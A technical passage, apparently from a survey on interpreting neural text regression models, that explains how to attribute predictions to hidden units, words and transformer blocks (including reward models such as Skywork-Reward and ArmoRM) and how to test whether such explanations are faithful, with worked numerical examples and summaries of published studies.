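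The 2026 studies examine neurons inside the transformer's feed-forward blocks, but a linear head usually takes in the vector passed from block to block, as in the BERT study. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to overlap in that vector but not in the neurons. If so, the old pessimism and the new optimism about labeling units could both be right, and the numbers that the head weighs directly would be the hard ones to label.

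Some of the results may well carry over to reward models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 feed-forward neurons almost fully accounted for how a model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They measured the difference between the two words' scores, a single number computed much as a linear head computes a reward, so their method should work on a reward model with little change.

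Reward models also start out as language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, although they studied models that still write text. One could test this directly in reward models by checking whether descriptions of a language model's neurons still predict their activations after the model becomes a reward model. The same test would make little sense for Roemmele's five units or Bitvai and Cohn's network, because their hidden layers learned only from ratings or revenues.

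## Measuring how much a hidden unit adds to the prediction

How much a hidden unit adds to the prediction depends on its activation and on how the rest of the network uses it, so a unit can respond strongly to a text while barely changing the prediction. Suppose an essay grader has a unit whose activation reaches 9 whenever an essay mentions a place, but the linear head gives it a weight of 0.01. A heat map would show strong activation, but the unit adds only 0.09 points to the grade. Another unit with an activation of just 0.5 takes off 10 points if its weight is −20.

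### The exact split at the linear head

In the last hidden layer this is easy to measure, because the prediction is already a sum:

y = b + Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ

Unit j contributes wⱼhⱼ to the prediction, in the same units (dollars or points). For review B in the small film-review model, h1 contributes 20 × 1 = 20 points and h2 contributes −30 × 1 = −30 points.

Multiplying a unit's activation by its weight also removes an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the activation on every text and halving the weight would change neither their product nor any prediction.

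The product still depends on where zero lies. If someone added 5 to a unit's activation on every text and lowered the constant by 5wⱼ, the predictions would again stay the same, but the unit's contribution would rise by 5wⱼ. For a ReLU unit, zero at least means "off". The numbers that enter the head of a transformer can be positive or negative and have no such off state. Measuring each unit from its average solves this:

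y = ȳ + Σⱼ wⱼ(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)

Here h̄ⱼ is the unit's average over a set of texts, and ȳ is the average prediction for the same texts. If h1 averages 0.6 and h2 averages 0.1, the average rating is 50 + 12 − 3 = 59.

| Review | Average rating | From h1 | From h2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "great superb plot" | 59 | 20 × (1 − 0.6) = +8 | −30 × (0 − 0.1) = +3 | 70 |
| B: "not great" | 59 | 20 × (1 − 0.6) = +8 | −30 × (1 − 0.1) = −27 | 40 |

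In review A, h2 is off but still contributes 3 points, because some reviews in the collection contain negated praise and this one doesn't. This makes sense if we want to explain why the film did better than average. A different collection would have different averages, which would change the contributions.

Hidden units' contributions add up exactly to the prediction only if the output layer is linear. Choi and colleagues' essay grader ends in a sigmoid, so the contributions add up to the sigmoid's input rather than the grade.

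### Regression activation maps

With average pooling, the same arithmetic also divides the prediction among positions in the text. Let aₜⱼ be the activation of unit j at word t, in a text of m words. The pooled activation is hⱼ = (1/m) Σₜ aₜⱼ. Putting this into the head and changing the order of the sums gives

y = b + Σₜ rₜ, with rₜ = (1/m) Σⱼ wⱼaₜⱼ

The score rₜ is the share of word t. Colouring each word by its share produces a regression activation map. For example, take a text of four words and two units with weights 8 and −4, and let the constant be 10:

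| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (weight 8) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 (weight −4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum | 16 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Share of the prediction | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

The shares add up to 7, and adding the constant gives a prediction of 17. A heat map of unit 1 alone would show words 3 and 4 in the same colour. The regression activation map gives word 4 twice the share of word 3, because unit 2 lowers word 3's share.

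The idea comes from image recognition. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used such maps to show which parts of a photograph led a network to a label, and noted that the technique also works for regression. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Yang, 2017) then applied it to a network that rates eye damage in photographs of the retina from 0 to 4. Wang and Yang removed the fully connected layers that usually stand between pooling and output to make the sum possible. Agreement with the doctors' ratings fell only slightly, from 0.845 for the network they started from to 0.841.

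However, their maps and that score come from different networks. Wang and Yang removed more layers and retrained the shortened networks to get finer maps. Maps from 128-pixel and 256-pixel versions of the same photograph highlighted different regions, and they averaged the two. A map adds up to the prediction of the network that produced it, but not necessarily to that of another network trained for the same task.

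A word's share also differs from the effect of deleting it. Deleting word 1 leaves three words in the example, and the averages become 2/3 and 1/3. If the other activations stay the same, the prediction falls from 17 to 14, a drop of 3, although the word's share is 4. Deleting word 2, whose share is zero, raises the prediction from 17 to 19.3, because the sum of the other words' activations is then divided by three instead of four.

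#### Maximum pooling

Under maximum pooling, unit 1 in the example has its maximum activation, 2, at word 1, and unit 2 has its maximum, 1, at word 3, so the prediction is 10 + 16 − 4 = 22. Words 1 to 4 score 16, 0, −4 and 0. These scores plus 10 still equal the prediction, but word 4 now scores 0 even though it activates unit 1. If two words tie for the maximum, there is no rule for which one should get the score.

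The score also overstates how much the prediction depends on the word. Without word 1, the maximum of unit 1 falls only to 1, so the prediction drops by 8 points, not 16.

Every unit has a highest score in a text, even if nothing there is relevant to it. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) therefore considers a threshold below which that score counts as zero. Zhou and colleagues give a reason to use average pooling instead of max pooling. A network with max pooling can do well by finding one distinctive part of an object, whereas average pooling rewards finding all of it. In their tests, the two kinds of pooling recognised objects about equally well, but average pooling was slightly better at locating them, with an error of 43.0% against 45.3%.

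#### Position and word in a transformer

The derivation assigns shares to positions, but in a transformer the vector at each position also reflects other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT. The proportion of a vector that comes from its own word shrinks with every layer, although that word usually remains the largest single contributor. Most of the rest comes from nearby words. With average pooling, the share that a transformer's regression activation map assigns to a position therefore partly reflects the words around it.

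With last-token pooling, the last position gets the entire score and every other word gets zero, so the split by word doesn't show which words influenced the prediction. In many reward models, the last token is just a marker that ends the reply. The split among hidden units is still exact, but tracing the units back to words requires another method, such as gradients or occlusion.

### Conductance for units in earlier layers

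A unit in an earlier layer has no weight in the head and affects the prediction only through later units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, adapted integrated gradients to this case. As the input moves from the baseline to the real text, a unit's activation changes, and each small change moves the prediction by the slope at that point. The unit's conductance is the total of these movements:

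Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂ŷ/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

where α is the position on that path, as in integrated gradients. For the last layer before a linear head, this reduces to wⱼ times the change in the unit's activation. For any layer that all information passes through, the conductances add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. The neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward block don't form such a layer, because some information bypasses the block.

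One can also break conductance down by word, which connects the two kinds of explanation. For review B, with the empty review as the baseline:

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | +20 | −15 | +5 |
| "not" | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Total | +20 | −30 | −10 |

The right-hand column shows the integrated gradients of the two words. The table shows that "great" gets +5 because it adds 20 points as praise and subtracts 15 as half of a negated phrase.

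Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the method on a sentiment network with 256 units, each covering three to six neighbouring words, followed by maximum pooling. They compared several scores with ablation, which means switching off one unit at a time and recording the change in the output. On 100 sentences, the average correlations with the ablation effects were:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.19 |
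| Gradient times activation | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Average gradient along the path, without the change in activation | −0.43 |

The first row confirms that a unit's activation is a poor guide to its importance, partly because ReLU activations are never negative and so can't distinguish units that raise the score from units that lower it. Gradient times activation did best, but the researchers consider this partly an artefact, since removing a single unit is almost the same experiment as taking a gradient. The choice of score therefore seems best made to suit the question. Gradient times activation suits the question of what happens when one unit is off, while conductance accounts for the whole distance from the baseline.

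Nearly all the units contributed to predicting either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Three units had high conductance for "not good". Among about 4,000 other sentences, those that gave these units high conductance mostly contained negation or faint praise, with some errors. These three units are a counterpart to h2 in the small model, though they are less selective.

Conductance was slow to compute until Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed, in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, that its formula is the same as integrated gradients applied directly to the hidden layer, which standard software can calculate. To test the scores when several units change at once, they took a network that recognises handwritten digits, reset the 10% of units that differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores.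 Conductance was no more accurate than the gradient times the change in activation. Another method, DeepLIFT, had a little over half the error of those two methods in one layer and slightly less error in the other, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

Conductance is still in use. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) applies it and five other scores to a language model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and combines the six scores because their results differ so much.

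### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation requires a replacement value for the unit's activation, just as occlusion requires a filler. In review B, setting h2 to zero raises the rating by 30 points, and setting it to its average of 0.1 raises it by 27. At the linear head, setting a unit to its average removes exactly its contribution, wⱼ(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ). No such rule holds in earlier layers, because changing a unit there also changes later units.

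Activation patching replaces a hidden unit's activation with its value from a run on a second text. Copying h2 from review B into the run on review A lowers A's rating from 70 to 40, so this one unit accounts for the whole difference between the two ratings. The method suits reward models well because their training data already consist of pairs of replies. To test whether a component is necessary for a high reward, one can copy its activation from the rejected reply into the run on the preferred reply and see whether the reward falls. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is sufficient to produce a high reward.

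Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that measuring each component's effect takes a separate run of the model, and that a complete account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs because their effects don't simply add up. Gradients can estimate all the effects at once but sometimes miss components that matter. They instead train a ranking of the components. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, uses patching to remove most of the others' influence, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. The method leads a public benchmark for finding the parts of a language model that a task depends on. The benchmark uses the difference between two words' scores, so the method should also work for the difference between two rewards.

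### Contribution against patching in two reward models

In April 2026, Nadaf compared contributions with patching effects in two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, and each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every block adds its output to a running vector, known as the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the word embedding and 64 block outputs. The reward is therefore

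r = b + w · (embedding) + Σ w · (attention output) + Σ w · (feed-forward output)

where w is the head's weight vector. This is the split wⱼhⱼ again, with whole blocks in place of single units.

This split has two limitations. First, the models normalise the final vector before it reaches the head, which rescales every term by a factor that depends on all of them. Second, ArmoRM has 19 heads for different qualities and weights them differently for each prompt. The software uses the average of the 19 heads by default, so its split of ArmoRM's reward is approximate.

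The last layers contribute the most. On 200 pairs of replies about helpfulness, Skywork-Reward's last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for 199 pairs, the second-last for 196 and the third-last for 186. ArmoRM's last feed-forward block was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category, but the ranking below it varied more.

Applying the head to the running vector after each layer gives a similar result. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached half its final size 64% to 78% of the way through, depending on the category. This doesn't prove that the earlier layers encode no preference, because the head was trained only on the final vector, and earlier layers may represent the same information in another form.

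#### Correlations near zero or below

Nadaf then patched all 64 blocks, copying each one's output from the rejected reply into the run on the preferred reply. If contributions showed which blocks matter, the two rankings should agree. These are the rank correlations between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the patching effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings:

| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
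|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork-Reward, the last three feed-forward blocks made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The first two feed-forward blocks had the largest patching effects (30.31 and 11.53), followed by the first attention block (6.09). For correctness, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

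Two mechanisms can produce such a reversal. Early blocks contribute little directly, but all later processing builds on their output. Late blocks can have backups that take over when they fail. A small example has both. An early unit e detects praise, a later unit p copies it, and a still later unit q = max(0, e − p) switches on only if p is missing. The rating is 50 + 20p + 20q. For a review with praise:

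| Unit | Activation | Contribution at the head | Drop in rating when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| p | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contributions attribute the points to p, and ablations attribute them to e. Both are correct, because contributions show which term added the points to the sum, while ablations show what the rating depends on.

Nadaf attributes the results for the late blocks to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when a late block changes. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward block, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. A simpler possibility is that the block adds a large but nearly equal amount to both replies' rewards, so swapping one reply's output for the other's changes almost nothing. A fair comparison would use the difference between a block's contributions to the two replies. Also, if the replies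 have different numbers of tokens, copying activations position by position may not line up the final tokens, which are the only ones the head uses.

The large early effects also need careful interpretation, because some of their size probably comes from the patching itself. Patching the first block combines one reply's word embeddings with another reply's processing, a state that no real text produces. One effect, 30.31, is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between the rewards of the two replies in that category. The software can flag patched activations that are far from normal ones, and running that check would be a good first step.

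The evidence is limited because each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, the first in its category, and compares whole blocks rather than neurons. With 64 blocks, some of the correlations are statistically significant for their pair, but they may not hold for other pairs. Running more pairs is slow, since patching all the blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the split. The experiment shows that the two rankings can differ completely, but not how often they do or whether single neurons behave the same way.

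### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for reward-like units in language models that have no reward head. They trained a probe, a small regression network that takes a layer's hidden vector as input and predicts whether the model's answer to a mathematical problem will be right.

They ranked the numbers in the vector by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1% of the numbers as from the full vector, and the researchers call these remaining numbers "value neurons". Predictions were only moderately good before the model had written anything, but much better by the end of the answer.

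A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model depends on these units, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on a set of mathematical problems, of which the unchanged model solved 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons set to 0 | Random 1% set to 0 | 1% chosen by Wanda, a pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
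| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Turning off units chosen with a probe for the next word made no difference either, with accuracy staying between 75.2% and 77.4%. Turning off the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy more on mathematics and science than on factual recall. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on a second mathematics test and from 82.2% to 66.2% on a science test. On two tests of factual recall, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

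These units clearly matter for solving problems, but it is less clear whether they matter because they estimate success. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may overlap with the few that have very large activations. Zeroing those could disrupt a model whatever they represent. Long chains of reasoning are also easier to disrupt than one-line answers about facts, which could explain why the effect was selective. A more direct test would slightly raise or lower the value neurons' activations and check whether the model's confidence changes while its ability to calculate stays intact.

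### Sparse autoencoders in reward models

If single units mix several concepts, their contributions are exact but hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the hidden vector as a sum of features, of which only a few are active on any text. With fᵢ for the activation of feature i and dᵢ for its direction in the hidden vector,

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + constant

and the reward becomes approximately Σᵢ fᵢ(w · dᵢ) plus a constant. Each feature thus has a fixed effect per unit of activation, w · dᵢ. The sum is only approximate, because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the vector perfectly, and whatever it misses goes unexplained. This version also works only for the vector that enters the head. For features in earlier layers, one has to ablate them and run the rest of the model.

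A 2024 experiment did this on a reward model with about 7 billion weights, using autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers. It used a gradient estimate to pick 300 promising features, then measured their true effects by ablation. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one reply's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses or raised it for thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's reward considerably.

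Removing the features rarely cancelled the whole effect of an edit. Replies with web addresses still scored worse without the five strongest address features. Either other features had the same effect, or the autoencoder had missed part of the mechanism. The reward model was also weak, and some of the test replies looked unlike anything in its training data, so its crude preferences may not be typical of newer models.

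#### Building the features into the model

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by making the features part of the reward model. The researchers train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discard the layers above it, and attach a linear head to the features. The reward is then exactly Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the linear head. In the larger version, the autoencoder has 65,536 features and keeps the 192 strongest for each reply.

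GPT-4o labelled the features from the texts that activate them. One for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080 in the head, and one for harmful advice has −0.00088. The label "ethical considerations" fits less well, because the texts for that feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which suggests polite closing phrases as much as ethics. The weights alone don't rank the features by importance, since a feature's contribution to a reply is its weight times its activation.

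Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Rewards for safe answers to risky prompts rose clearly, and rewards for all other replies hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the arithmetic, because changing one weight in a sum can affect only the replies on which that feature is active. The experiment does show that the feature is active mainly on safe answers to risky prompts.

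The redesign didn't reduce accuracy. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a larger conventional model trained by the team that published the training data. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on every token, instead of only on the ends of sentences, gave a score of 71.5. However, the breakdown can explain only this new model's scores, not those of existing reward models.

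It is also doubtful that this breakdown is the only reasonable one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known faults of sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, features that absorb parts of others, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. If two duplicate features both stand for harmful advice and split the penalty evenly, each looks half as important as the concept is. A second autoencoder with different features could also give a different list of reasons for the same reward, even though both lists added up correctly.

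## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The main ways of scoring words can give very different scores to the same word in the same text. In the small film-review model, they disagree even on whether a word helps or hurts:

| Review and rating | Word | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "great superb plot", 70 | "great" | +4 | +20 | +12 | +20 |
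| A | "superb" | 0 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| B: "not great", 40 | "great" | −10 | −10 | +5 | +5 |
| B | "not" | −30 | −30 | −15 | −15 |

For "great" in review B, two methods give −10, the effect of deleting or weakening the word. The other two give +5, the word's share of the difference between review B's rating and the empty review's rating. All four scores are correct because the methods measure different things, so disagreement between methods does not by itself show that one of them is wrong.

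In a large network, nobody can check the scores by hand. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but this definition is too vague to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions. First, the scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within some tolerance. For deleting "great" from review B, the correct score is −10, not +5. Second, the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way, which addresses the unfamiliar-input objection.

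Sarpong and Commey list several measures of faithfulness that aren't equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy this by construction, so the check can only reveal whether they were approximated badly.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test removes words in order of their scores, highest first, and records the prediction after each removal. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change quickly. An insertion curve instead tracks the prediction as words are added to an empty text in the same order, and it should quickly approach the prediction for the full text.

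Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, describe the usual summary of a deletion curve, the average change over all N removals:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ŷ(x) − ŷ(x without the first i words in the order)]

Removing the highest-scoring words first gives a measure called comprehensiveness, which should be high. Removing the lowest-scoring words first gives one version of sufficiency, which should be low.

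In review A, removing "great", "superb" and "plot" in that order lowers the rating by a total of 4, then 20, then 20 points. The average drop is 14.7, the highest of any order. Ranking the words by Shapley value gives this order. The other three methods score both "superb" and "plot" at zero, and if the software breaks the tie by removing "plot" second, the average drop is 9.3.

#### Numbers that can move either way

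These tests come from classification, where removing the words that support the predicted class should lower its probability. In regression, removing an important word can move the prediction in either direction, so a large rise is as good a sign of importance as a large fall. In review B, for example, removing "not" raises the predicted rating by 30 points.

In *BEExAI*, a benchmark of explanation methods for tabular data, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) rank inputs by the absolute size of their scores and measure the absolute change in the prediction. They show why with a regression model for a dataset of diamonds. When they used the raw scores, their curve dropped, levelled off and then dropped again, because the inputs with strongly negative scores came last. When they used absolute values, the largest effects came first.

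This solves the ordering problem but ignores the sign, so an explanation with every sign reversed would get the same result. In review B, all four methods rank "not" above "great" by absolute size, so this test can't distinguish −10 from +5. Effects can also cancel out. If one word adds 10 points and another subtracts 10, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, as if neither mattered.

A stricter test would draw two curves, one for removing words with positive scores, which should lower the prediction, and one for removing words with negative scores, which should raise it. The result can still depend on the order of removal. In review B, removing "great" first supports its score of −10, but removing it once "not" is gone supports a positive score. Edin and colleagues note the related criticism that a deletion test is itself a kind of attribution method and may mainly favor methods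 that resemble it.

Some tests, such as the one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), count how often the predicted label changes. A predicted revenue changes at least slightly after almost any edit, so a regression version would need to count only changes larger than a set tolerance, such as one grade.

#### Comparing different models

A deletion score also depends on how the model works, even if the explanation is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights explain each model exactly, but comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher because it depends mostly on one input, so it loses most of its output when that input is removed first.

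Real models differ even more. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the best possible score was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal can produce:

normalised score = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

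Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest texts, so the search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For BERT, this took about a minute for a hundred-word text. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of methods within one model. At least eleven studies in leading conferences and journals had compared models without normalising.

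This correction matters even more for regression, because the raw score has the same unit as the model's predictions. A deletion score of 3 could mean three points on a 60-point essay scale or three million dollars, and a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Sithakoul and colleagues rescale the true values to run from 0 to 1 before training. Edin and colleagues' formula removes the unit without retraining, because multiplying every prediction by a constant leaves the normalised score unchanged.

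### Comparing an explanation with random words

Removing almost any words can damage a text, so a large change in the prediction doesn't prove that an explanation identified the important words. Sithakoul and colleagues therefore compare their curves with curves for random scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) build a statistical test on the same idea in *ICE*. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other texts. They then do the same with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserve less of the prediction than the explanation's selection does.

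One study tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models on four classification tasks. In 18 of the 56 combinations that used deletion, the win rate was below 50%, so the explanation did worse than chance. Most of these were gradient explanations that gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

Switching from deleting text to replacing it could reverse the result. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between the two edits as strong evidence and a gap as a measure of uncertainty. That seems sensible, since both edits change four fifths of the text and neither result is obviously correct.

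Their measure of how much of a prediction survives needs adjusting for regression. It is

(ŷ(kept words) − ŷ(empty text)) / (ŷ(full text) − ŷ(empty text))

and higher counts as better. Suppose the full review gets 70 and the empty one 50. A selection that gets 90 would score 2 and beat one that gets exactly 70, which scores 1. Measuring the distance from the full prediction would avoid this. Review B is a harder case, because "great" alone gets 70 and "not" alone gets 50, while the full review gets 40. No single word preserves the prediction, because the low rating comes from the pair.

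### Planting a known cause

Deletion tests have no known correct answer to compare an explanation with. Bastings and colleagues created one by planting tokens that determined a text's label. In that experiment, the L2 norm of the gradient worked best for BERT. They ran it because explanation methods disagreed, much as they do in the table above. In one film review, the L2 norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one.

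The researchers planted three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token sets the label. In the second, the token counts only if another token is present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The two-token rules resemble shortcuts that real models learn, such as looking for "3 out of 10" in a review, where "3" alone means little. The researchers also scattered single tokens from these rules through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a planted token didn't always indicate an artificial example.

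Bastings and colleagues' protocol transfers easily to regression, where it could test the size of each token's attribution as well as the ranking. A tester could add 10 points to the grade of every training essay that contains a made-up token. If inserting the token then raises the trained model's prediction by about 10, the explanation should give it about +10. If the 10 points are added only when two made-up tokens appear together, occlusion gives each token +10 and Shapley values give each +5. Both are right because they measure different things, so the tester has to decide which one the explanation should measure before scoring it.

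In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) check explanations against a known answer without retraining the model. They join fragments of posts from different newsgroups, and a classifier predicts a topic for the joined text. The word that the explanation method scores highest should come from a fragment on that topic. This test is harder to apply to regression, because the predicted number for a joined text doesn't correspond to a particular fragment.

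The opposite approach is to test an explanation method where there is nothing to find. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a setting in which no particular word or position should carry information about the label. If a method still consistently favours certain words or positions, it is itself biased.

An explanation method should at least be able to find a planted token, because the token is a strong and simple cause. But a planted token can't reproduce the case of a network that grades essays on their argument, which may use hundreds of weak clues.

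### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the coloured text looks much the same, the colours can't depend on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues popularised this test in 2018 with their work on image classifiers. Testers often randomise the last layer first and work down to see which layers an explanation depends on.

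The small model shows why the last layer is a good place to start. Swapping the two weights in its head gives y = 50 − 30h1 + 20h2. Review B still gets 40, but praise lowers the rating and negated praise raises it. The Shapley value of "great" changes from +5 to −20, and the value of "not" changes from −15 to +10. The heat maps of h1 and h2 don't change, because activations don't depend on the head.

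The occlusion score for "great" stays at −10 after the exchange, while the score for "not" changes from −30 to +20. The test should therefore compare whole explanations, preferably over many texts. Passing it is only weak evidence that an explanation matches the model, since an explanation with all its signs reversed would also pass.

### Finding the wrong words in a translation

The largest tests on a text regression task come from machine translation, where the explanation of a quality score should point to the words that are wrong. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) ran this test as a competition in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*.

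Annotators rated translations on a scale from 1 to 100 and marked the words in both the source sentence and the translation that justified their rating. In one example, a Romanian sentence about pursuing retreating Austrians was translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators marked "withdrawal", and two marked "Austria" and "in". Words counted as errors if a majority of annotators marked them.

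The test covered 3,355 imperfect translations in four language pairs. Competitors submitted a predicted rating for each sentence and a score for each word. In the main track, they could not train on word-level labels from people. One measure was recall at K: for a translation with K wrong words, it is the share of them among the K highest-scoring words. For words in the translation, the results were:

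| System | Source of the word scores | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Attention trained on automatically generated error labels | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| IST-Unbabel, open track | Training on human word labels | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| CUNI-Prague, open track | Training on word labels | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
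| IST-Unbabel, main track | Attention weights | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gringham | Matching words across the two languages | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| CLIP-UMD | LIME and a detector of differences in meaning | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| HeyTUDa | Combined gradient methods | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Baseline | LIME | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Baseline | SHAP | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
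| Baseline | Random scores | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on word-level errors clearly helped, even when the errors were artificial. Whether a word is a mistranslation depends almost entirely on context, and Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did badly because they scored the words' initial embeddings, which contain no information about context.

A system could identify wrong words well without rating sentences well. For German–Chinese, NICT-Kyoto found 57% of the wrong words, but its sentence ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings. CLIP-UMD had the best correlation, 0.50, but found 27% of the wrong words. A system trained to detect errors may produce a useful list of errors that has little to do with how it rated the sentence.

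#### CometKiwi and the choice of attention heads

The WMT machine translation conference ran a similar task in 2022. *COMETKIWI* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) won it for all but two language pairs, with an average recall at K of 0.486. A transformer runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. *COMETKIWI* multiplied each head's attention weights by the size of a gradient, so that attention counted for more where it affected the rating.

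They then averaged the five heads whose scores best matched human error marks on a separate set of translations. On translations with detailed error annotations, adding the gradient raised the average of three accuracy measures from 0.510 to 0.524, and averaging the selected heads raised it to 0.563. The larger gain came from selecting heads that agreed with people. This selection is useful for finding errors, but it makes the result weaker evidence about how the model computes its rating.

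#### COMET and UniTE

*The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) studied two quality models that also receive a correct reference translation. COMET processes the source, translation and reference separately and then combines their vectors, while UniTE processes them together. The best explanation method depended on this difference. Attention times gradient worked best for UniTE, with an average recall at K of 0.351. For COMET, the best method measured how closely each word's vector matched that of any word in the reference, and reached 0.352. The L2 norm of the gradient reached 0.250.

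Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the models use information about individual wrong words. The evidence for COMET is weaker than it looks, because the matching method never uses the layers that turn the vectors into a rating. Randomising those layers would ruin the ratings but leave the word scores unchanged. Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how COMET combines the sentence vectors.

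They also inserted serious errors into correct translations. Invented content was the easiest to find. COMET's explanations did poorly on wrong numbers, wrong names and negation, which fits other studies that found COMET too lenient towards such errors. The explanations led to a claim that anyone can check directly by changing a number in a translation and seeing how far COMET's rating falls.

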